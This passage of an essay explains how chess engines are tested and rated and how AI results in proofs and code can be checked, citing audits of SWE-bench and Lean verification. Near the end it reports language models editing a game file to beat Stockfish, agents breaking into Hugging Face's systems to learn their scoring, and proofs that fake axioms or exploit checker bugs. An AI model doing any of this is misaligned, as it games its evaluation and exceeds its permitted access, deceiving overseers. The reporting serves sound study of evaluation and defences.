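For example, suppose three players play matches against each other. A is 100 points better than B in their match, B is 100 points better than C, and A is only 50 points better than C. Each player's rating is its average lead over all three players, counting a lead of 0 over itself. A gets (0 + 100 + 50)/3 = 50, B gets (−100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 0, and C gets (−50 − 100 + 0)/3 = −50.

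These ratings predict that A leads B by 50, B leads C by 50 and A leads C by 100. Subtracting the predictions from the results leaves A ahead of B by 50, B ahead of C by 50 and C ahead of A by 50. This remainder is a pure circle, which no choice of ratings would remove. If the original results had been a pure circle, all three players would have been rated 0, and the ratings would have predicted level matches.

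Balduzzi and colleagues found a circle in the published results of AlphaGo, among two versions of the program and a rival called Zen. They proposed capturing such patterns by giving each player a few extra numbers alongside its rating. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, then measured how common circles are at different levels of play. For several games, from simple board games to StarCraft II, they took large sets of players and counted the circles each player belonged to. Circles were most common among players of middling strength and became rarer towards the top and bottom. The title describes the shape this makes when strength is the vertical axis and the variety of circles is the width.

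Developers who accept each new version because it beat the last one could go in a circle, with the program winning every match but returning to where it started after three steps. Stockfish's regression tests against an older release would detect such a circle. Hair's tournament ranked 57 versions nearly in order of date, which is further evidence against large circles in Stockfish's early development.

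Small circles are harder to rule out. After the matches described earlier, Schröder's list had Leela 4 points above Stockfish 18, although Stockfish won their match by 1,520 points to 1,480. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Leela Chess Zero's FAQ gives a related reason for not naming a best network. One network might draw well against Stockfish but also draw too often with weak engines, while another beats the weak engines but loses badly to Stockfish.

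### Why 3,800 is not a human rating

The best human players have ratings a little above 2800. If an engine's 3800 rating were on the same scale, it would be 1,000 points ahead, and a 2800 player would draw about one game in 160 against it and lose the rest. Nobody has tested this. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a human rating for the engine is almost impossible to determine, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. If a grandmaster lost 100 games in a row, we would learn only that the gap was probably more than about 725 points.

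Engine lists reach numbers like 3800 through a long series of comparisons between engines. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processor cores, at 3792 on its May 2026 blitz list, which is based on nearly two million games by 2,782 programs. Only the weaker programs play near the level of human players, and the rest of the scale depends on results between machines.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tried to keep its list in line with human ratings while the best human players could still compete with computers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's list of corrections, which Kominek reproduced in De Billoëz's thread, the SSDF lowered the whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. It lowered the list by another 100 points in 2000 because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with human ratings.

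Pohl replied in the same thread that these corrections were evidence that computer ratings always inflate. Kominek disagreed. Federations for human players update ratings after each event, and new players can bring too many or too few points into the pool. Engine testers usually calculate all the ratings at once from all the games, so points can't build up in this way. Kominek preferred to say that some conditions stretch the scale and others compress it.

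His description fits the SSDF's problem better. Kaufman, in *elo ratings in stockfish*, also wrote that engine ratings are known to overstate differences on the human scale. Suppose that 100 points on the human scale show up as 125 points in games between engines. An engine 400 points above the anchor on the human scale will then be rated 500 points above it. Lowering the whole list by 100 points corrects that engine's rating but makes the anchor's rating 100 points too low, and the next strong engine will be rated too high again.

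Some testers have tried better anchors. A participant in *The Stockfish ELO problem* described a list that uses tournament time limits and sets its level from matches between humans and computers, including those of the program Rebel. This helps near the level of those matches, but it can't show how far the scale is stretched a thousand points higher. Pohl has given up on comparing his ratings with human ones and calls them "Celo", for computer Elo, to make the difference clear.

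### Ratings from the quality of moves

Human ratings have risen too. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the world list with 2695. About thirty years later, Regan, Macieja and Haworth counted 45 players rated 2700 or higher in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. If a 2700 rating is supposed to mark a contender for the world title, this is inflation. Regan and colleagues asked whether 2700 players still play moves as good as those of earlier players with the same rating.

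To find out, they had the engine Rybka 3 analyse almost every major tournament in chess history. For each move, they subtracted Rybka's evaluation of the position after the move from its evaluation before. The move Rybka rated best had an error of 0, and a move that was worse by a fifth of a pawn had an error of 0.2. They left out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was already far ahead. For the tournaments since 1970, this left more than 3.3 million moves from 57,610 games.

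Players made errors about twice as large when they were half a pawn ahead or behind as when the position was level, probably because people judge differences in proportion to the size of the advantage. Regan and colleagues therefore corrected the raw averages by giving the same loss less weight when the position was already lopsided.

If ratings had inflated, players in a tournament with an average rating of 2600 in 2010 would have made larger errors than players in one with the same average in 1975. The errors did not grow. In tournaments with averages above 2650, they had fallen somewhat since 1990, which suggests slight deflation. The number of players rated above about 2200 had also grown along the smooth curve expected of a growing population with limited resources, so inflation was not needed to explain the increase.

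For a more exact measure, Regan and colleagues had Rybka evaluate all the reasonable moves in a position, not only the one the player chose. They fitted a model of how likely a player is to choose each move, given how much worse it is than the best one. From the fitted model, they calculated the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. They converted this to a rating with

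rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

Players rated about 2700 had an average error of 0.0572, which corresponds to a calculated rating of 2689. Players rated 2200 had an average error of 0.0883, which corresponds to 2210. When Regan and colleagues applied the method to games from the late 1970s and early 1990s, the calculated ratings largely matched those of players at the same level in 2006 to 2009.

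One objection is that Karpov would have played better with modern databases and opening theory. Regan and colleagues replied that they were measuring the moves on the board, regardless of how the player found them. Another objection is that the great strategists saw things that a search of limited depth would miss. They replied that today's top players also make fewer clear mistakes, which matters whatever one thinks about strategy. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since Rybka may still have undervalued the best strategic moves of earlier players.

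Their formula gives a player with no errors a rating of 3571. A simple calculation supports a similar limit. If a 2800 player could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the player would score 1%. That score corresponds to a gap of 798 points, which puts perfect play just below 3600. Stockfish is not a perfect player, but the CCRL lists rate it at 3829 and 4093, so those ratings must be on a different scale.

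This method also cannot give Stockfish a human rating. Rybka 3 was stronger than any of the people whose moves it evaluated, but it is far weaker than Stockfish. When Stockfish plays a better move than the one Rybka ranks first, the method counts the difference as an error. The test suites built from grandmasters' moves had the same limit, and using a stronger engine to evaluate the moves would only raise the playing strength at which the problem begins.

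## Finding errors that winning matches does not reveal

A mistake affects a match only if it changes the result of a game. If an engine plays a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one, but its opponent misses the winning reply, the game still ends in a draw. Two versions of the same engine are especially likely to miss the same reply. Even when the opponent finds it, both versions make the original mistake about equally often, so the losses cancel in the match score.

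Repairing such a weakness improves an engine's results only to the extent that opponents were exploiting it. If the repair saves half a point in one game out of 1,000, the average score rises by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. Assuming the same noise as in the earlier example of the long test, a patch with this gain passes both of Fishtest's stages less than 4% of the time. If the old version exploits the weakness only a tenth as often, the patch passes about once in 1,000 attempts.

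Finding these weaknesses takes evidence other than match results. Researchers have checked engines against solved endings, looked for contradictions between an engine's evaluations, collected positions that people understand better than engines do, and trained opponents solely to beat one program.

### Endings with known results

Tablebases give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to grade Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. The paper counted a move as a mistake if it worsened the result, and left out positions where every move leads to the same result.

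They tested two networks from the same training run, one from near the start and one that was the best available by May 2021. Each network chose its moves first without any search and then after searching 400 positions. Added up over the nine endings in the study, the mistakes were as follows:

| | No search | 400 positions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,062,448 (1 in 10) | 171,949 (1 in 120) |
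| Strong network | 47,586 (1 in 435) | 714 (1 in 29,000) |

More than half of the last 714 mistakes came from endings in which each side has a king and one pawn. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it used search.

Without search, the strong network did worse on rarer kinds of position. In the ending of queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws. The network misplayed 2% of those draws but only 0.15% of the wins. Its training games probably included few such draws, though Haque and colleagues did not check.

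A little search can also make a move worse. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move. But the network also estimates the value of each position, and it gave a slightly higher value to a king move that only draws. The search relies on those values, so Leela played the king move after searching 400, 800 or 1,600 positions. It returned to the pawn move after about 2,700.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found that different engines go wrong in different endings. With a rook on each side and no search, Stockfish missed 1.63% of the wins and Leela 0.23%. With queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish misplayed 0.54% of the draws and Leela 3.44%. In that second ending, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5% of those it got right. People rarely miss the chance to take an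 opponent's last pawn. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, so these rates don't describe them at full strength.

Tablebases provide ground truth, but only for positions that an engine could look up during a game. Nobody knows whether an engine that errs once in 29,000 small endings errs more or less often in a crowded middlegame. The grading also ignores progress toward a win. An engine that kept a winning position forever without winning would get a perfect mark, but in a real game it would draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

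### Evaluations that contradict each other

For middlegame positions, a tester can compare an engine's evaluations with one another. Suppose an engine scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and it gives +0.4 to one position and −0.2 to another that must have the same value. At least one of the two scores is off by 0.3 or more, and the tester can tell this without knowing the true value or which score is wrong.

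In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to Leela in four ways. They swapped the colours, giving each side the other's set-up. They rotated and reflected boards without pawns or castling, where direction doesn't matter. Where only one move was legal, they compared the evaluations before and after it. Finally, they let Leela play the move it recommended and checked that its evaluation stayed about the same, since the first evaluation already assumed the best move.

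Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which Fluri and colleagues regard as enough for superhuman play.

| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by over 0.1 | Scores differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

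The rotated boards were random arrangements of pieces that would seldom arise in a game, which may be why they had the highest failure rate. The other checks used middlegame positions from master games. In one of these positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force mate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

Searching more positions reduces failures, but slowly. In the recommended-move check, the share of differences above 0.1 was 32.9% with one position searched, 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. From 400 to 3,200 positions, each doubling removed about 42% of the remaining failures. If that trend continued, cutting the share from 0.5% to 0.005% would take about 330 times as much search.

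Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps the ones with the largest contradictions, and alters and combines them to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random boards and in 0.2 to 0.5% of the boards the algorithm produced.

A match can reveal little about an engine's consistency, as the results for Stockfish show. Version 15.1 could still use the old expert-written evaluation instead of the neural network. Fluri and colleagues gave each form of the engine enough search to win about half the points against Leela, so the two were about equally strong. This took 81,000 positions per move with the network and 4.1 million with the old evaluation. When the colours in a position were swapped, the engine's score changed by more than 0.25 in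 4.7% of positions with the network and only 1.4% with the old evaluation. The extra search probably explains most of this difference, because the old evaluation did no better than the network when it also got 81,000 positions.

An engine can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that scored every position 0 would pass all four checks. A developer could also make Leela pass the colour check by averaging its evaluations of each position and the colour-swapped version, but any error common to both would remain. Fluri and colleagues accept this, and say that nobody should fully trust a future model merely because it passes simple checks like these.

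### Locked positions

None of these checks catches an error that the engine makes in all equivalent positions. The best-known examples occur in fortresses, positions where the side with less material can keep the opponent out indefinitely.

The mathematician Roger Penrose designed a chess position that people could solve but computers were meant to get wrong, according to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*. Black is far ahead in material, but the pawns lock the board and White can move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. A person sees that Black has no way through. An engine searches millions of continuations, and Black is still far ahead at the end of nearly all of them because the search usually stops before the 50-move rule makes the game a draw.

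Engines score the position as winning for Black, yet they play it correctly. Datta pointed out in *In practical play, engines often fail to evaluate fortress positions* that an engine defending White's side finds the drawing moves even while it scores its position as lost. A match would therefore end in a correct draw despite the wrong evaluation.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 positions, including Penrose's position, variations on it, and other fortresses and blocked boards. An engine counted as solving a position if its evaluation after searching was close to the true result. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 solved 32% and Stockfish 15 solved 57%. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, solved 45% with a comparable amount of search.

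The team then tested whether AlphaZero could learn these positions. A version with a shorter training run at first solved fewer than 4% of them. (The paper uses two different margins of error, so its solve rates may not all be comparable.) When half of its training games started from puzzle positions, it solved 96%, although nobody gave it the answers. It also solved 15 of 17 positions it had not seen in training when its training included others of the same type. But when the researchers kept Penrose's original position and all its variations out of training, it solved only 2 of those 17. AlphaZero had learned particular kinds of locked position, but had not learned in general why locked positions are drawn.

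Many engine developers reply that such positions almost never arise in play. A commenter on the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* said that recognising fortresses has not added enough strength on Fishtest to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a version that recognised them but was slightly weaker overall. In the thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Muller doubted that it would have to be weaker, because a program that already counts each piece's available moves could detect with little extra computation that several pieces have none. Another participant in that thread called the idea a "no-go" for playing strength.

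The reply is reasonable if the aim is to win games, but it doesn't help someone who uses the engine to analyse a game and sees a winning score in a dead-drawn position.

Fortresses also arise in games between top engines. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a tournament game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, built one from a lost position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave itself a score of +7. Its score stayed above +3 (roughly a 99% chance of winning) for over 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, with no search, gave a 76% chance of a draw and strongly preferred the only move that holds the draw.

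In April 2025 Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress that Stockfish scored as an almost certain win for itself, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025), which annotates the game, notes that Stockfish still won the match. Another copy of Stockfish would misjudge fortresses in the same way, so it would have been much less likely to give up its queen for one. Self-play therefore probably understates how much this weakness hurts Stockfish against an opponent that evaluates fortresses correctly, though two games are too few to show how often that matters.

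### Opponents trained to beat one program

People found the fortress problem by noticing odd evaluations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated the search for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. They trained an attacker by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

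The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It induced KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing on points, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second attacker wins by capturing a large ring of connected KataGo stones. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger. Its estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

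This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

The attacker's score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points under the Elo formula. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, while KataGo beats professionals. Earlier work had found that such cycles become rarer among stronger players, but it measured only players that existed at the time, and nobody had yet trained one like the attacker.

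The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, playing without computer help, won over 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, no one had noticed the problem.

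KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the updated program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions for much longer. They trained their own version through nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. They also built a program around a different kind of network, a transformer, in case the original design was to blame. New attackers beat all three, even when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

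| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defences still helped. The version trained for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had already met. Against one new attacker, it lost 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

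Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that only ever plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in all its games but fails on rings. They had not tested this by training a strong program in another way.

This kind of check can also give false reassurance, because a low win rate may reflect a weak attacker and not a sound program. In three of the nine rounds the attacker did rather badly, but only because it had got stuck. The final attacker also beat the versions of KataGo from those rounds.

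*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them, though this result comes from a single training run per program. Neither of the Go papers tested an attack on a chess engine, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

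### Engines as answer keys

Researchers also use chess engines to mark the answers of much weaker players, including language models. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. To produce them, a program played six random moves for each side and let a weakened Stockfish finish the game. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions where the weakened version had missed the single best move. The program discarded positions where that move was an obvious capture. A model gets a point only if it names Stockfish's best move.

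When Epoch AI published the puzzle set in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, both scored 75%. Stockfish is an excellent standard for grading players at this level, because when they disagree with it they are nearly always wrong.

Stockfish's answers are still estimates that depend on the version and the amount of search. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes giving newer versions of Stockfish some positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged in its match against AlphaZero. Versions 12 and 14 both judged one of them completely equal, a verdict that would have counted as wrong under an answer key made with version 8. An outside group audited Epoch AI's puzzles in October 2026 and approved them, but Epoch AI could not establish which version of Stockfish it had used to make them.

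Even a large search can miss a winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a famous composed puzzle with a forced mate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and had spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move.

Some tests depend on the engine's evaluation as well as its choice of move. *ChessQA* (2025) asks language models to estimate Stockfish's score for a position, choosing from five values between −400 and 400 hundredths of a pawn. If Stockfish scored a drawn fortress at 400, a model that correctly judged the position to be 0 would be marked wrong.

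Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded each move by how far it lowered Stockfish's evaluation, much as Regan and colleagues had done with Rybka. Pleiss and colleagues call this a heuristic that works well when averaged over many positions, which seems fair for models that often play illegal moves. The heuristic would be less reliable in a fortress, where a drop from +7 to +5 counts as a serious blunder even though the game was a draw before and after the move. In a third of their positions, the pieces were placed at random to make the positions unfamiliar to the models. These positions are also very different from the ones on which developers test Stockfish, so its evaluations may be less accurate there.

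As with Lang and Smith's test positions, errors in the answer key matter more as the players being tested improve. If Stockfish's answer is wrong in two of 100 puzzles, a model marked wrong on only four may have been right on two of them, and the score alone can't show whether it was.

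## AI systems whose results can be checked

Developers can improve Stockfish without understanding its moves because chess meets several conditions:

1. The rules decide the result, so nobody has to judge who won.
2. The result comes quickly and cheaply. One processor core finishes a short test game every 30 seconds on average.
3. Testers can repeat the trial almost without limit.
4. The test resembles the use. An engine does the same job in a test match as in a tournament, only faster and from odder openings.
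5. Winning is what the developers want.
6. The player cannot alter the scoring. An engine sends its moves to a separate program, which checks that they are legal and records the result.
7. A failed trial harms no one. A bad patch loses some games and wastes some electricity.

Even chess doesn't meet all of these conditions perfectly. For example, someone who uses an engine to analyse a locked position wants a correct evaluation, not a win. But chess comes much closer than most of the work people give to AI systems. Mathematics and programming are among the best candidates outside games, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program.

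### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), so mathematicians use software such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements assumed at the outset). The kernel checks the finished proof, so the result doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

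On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about a quantity called the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is ad − bc, and for larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant of a large table can be calculated with a fast method. The conjecture is that no fast method exists for the permanent if the only operations are addition and multiplication. A method is fast if the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

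Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's proof. The number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. However large k is, c × (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k × log n, so the permanent needs more operations than any fixed power allows. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, which is slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

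No series of trials could have established this, because a tester could try a million ways of calculating the permanent without finding a fast one, and the next might still work. A proof covers all of them at once. One valid proof is enough, so mathematics doesn't require the repeated trials used in chess, where a single win is almost no evidence.

Anthropic's proof came with a Lean version of 73,000 lines and OpenAI's with one of 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元. Aaronson writes that Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. The Chinese report points out that no human mathematician had yet gone through the proofs, and that Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in its files is the one in the paper, so a proof that Lean accepts could still be of the wrong theorem.

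Suppose the Lean definition of a calculation accidentally left out multiplication. With addition alone, nobody can calculate even ad + bc, so it would be easy to prove that the permanent has no fast method. The kernel would accept the proof, because every step follows from the definition as written. Only someone who knows what the conjecture means would notice the mistake.

People and software can divide the work of checking a result, as they did for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof with 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. The statement of the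 hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in those files was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People had to understand only the statement, which is tiny compared with the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Writing Lean code used to take the most work, but Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that AI now generates it. The same post said that Anthropic's full Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir" the week before.

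A less famous theorem may have no vetted statement to compare with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warned that nobody had yet systematically done the checks needed to interpret that code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for around 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who took compiling code as proof of a paper's main theorem would have been wrong about roughly one result in eight.

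A correct statement also may not settle the question people care about most. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, but doesn't settle it. Computational Complexity explains that calculations limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computer programs, so a task that is hard for such calculations might still be easy for a program.

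### Hidden tests for code

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. Programmers instead write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, uses such tests to grade AI systems. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must fix the problem without seeing the tests.

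The change must pass two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. Tests in one group failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the change solves the problem. Tests in the other group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the change has broken anything else. Suppose a function that adds up a list of prices crashes when the list is empty. A change that makes it return 0 for every list would pass a test with an empty list but fail an older test with three prices.

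The rules of chess define a win, but here success is judged by tests that a programmer wrote. A good solution can fail because a test checks for something that wasn't part of the task, and a bad one can pass because no test covers the case where it goes wrong.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that names the function something else would fail. The tests for another task came from a fix for three separate problems, but the task described only one of them.

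The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could pass them honestly, even a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures, much as Lang and Smith had warned about chess test positions.

Some models could solve faulty tasks because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the option was added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also got its own models and those of Anthropic and Google to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Memory helps far less in a chess match, because most games soon reach a position that is new to both engines.

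OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks.

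The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests too weak to reject an incomplete solution, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the set, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as tests for a detail the instructions leave out. When a test required such a detail, the model presumably guessed it, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it.

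### Passing tests and being useful

A software project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. They have to work with the code for years, so they turn down changes that work but are badly written. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

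METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate, for example, becomes 50% of the human rate. After this correction, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

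The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human fixes, which gives the 68% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. An acceptance rate of 34% could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62% of the human standard. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems.

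METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, in which most of the tasks that o3 often failed had serious faults. One likely reason is that a maintainer can reject a working but clumsy change that OpenAI's engineers would have called correct. Some of the changes in METR's sample also came from weaker models, whose failed changes were probably wrong more often.

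Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark that assesses whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI system's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Version 1.1 combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, including clean style and respect for the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, from October 2026, also assesses whether maintainers would merge the change.

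This is closer to what people want from a programmer, but it loses some of the simplicity of chess testing. A computer can run a test and report whether it passed, but someone or something has to grade whether a change respects a project's conventions, because that is partly a matter of judgement.

### When the player can change the score

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had language models play against the chess engine Stockfish and told them to win. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to cheat without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

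An engine like Stockfish can't cheat this way, since it only picks from the legal moves and has no access to the game's files. If it did have access, Fishtest would favor patches that tampered successfully. Suppose a patch made no difference to the engine's play but let it turn one game in 200 into a win by tampering. Those games would otherwise have averaged half a point, so the patch raises the score by 0.25 percentage points, or about 1.7 Elo points. That is an excellent gain by Stockfish's standards, and the patch would very probably pass a long match. A test that measured results more accurately would select for such tampering more reliably.

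In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A proof file could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. It could also run code that changes how Lean reads the statement or damages the computer checking the proof.

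To prevent this, Lean comes with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file with the statement of the theorem and a gap where the proof should go. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer, then exports it as plain data, which cannot run code. Outside that isolated part, it checks that the statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run several independently written kernels, so that a cheat would have to fool all of them.

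The kernels themselves can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but in response wrote a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. This checker was one of those that accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

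Software tests are harder to protect because the grader has to run the submitted code. That code could interfere with the testing program and make it report a pass every time. Keeping the tests hidden helps, but an agent that knows which testing program the project uses may be able to do this without seeing them.

Failed trials are also harmless as long as the system being tested stays isolated. If it produces a bad proof or a broken program on a sealed computer, the tester can try again. Developers of a system that gives medical advice can't let it misadvise ten thousand patients in order to measure a small improvement, and some of its mistakes would take years to show up.

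### A few hundred tasks

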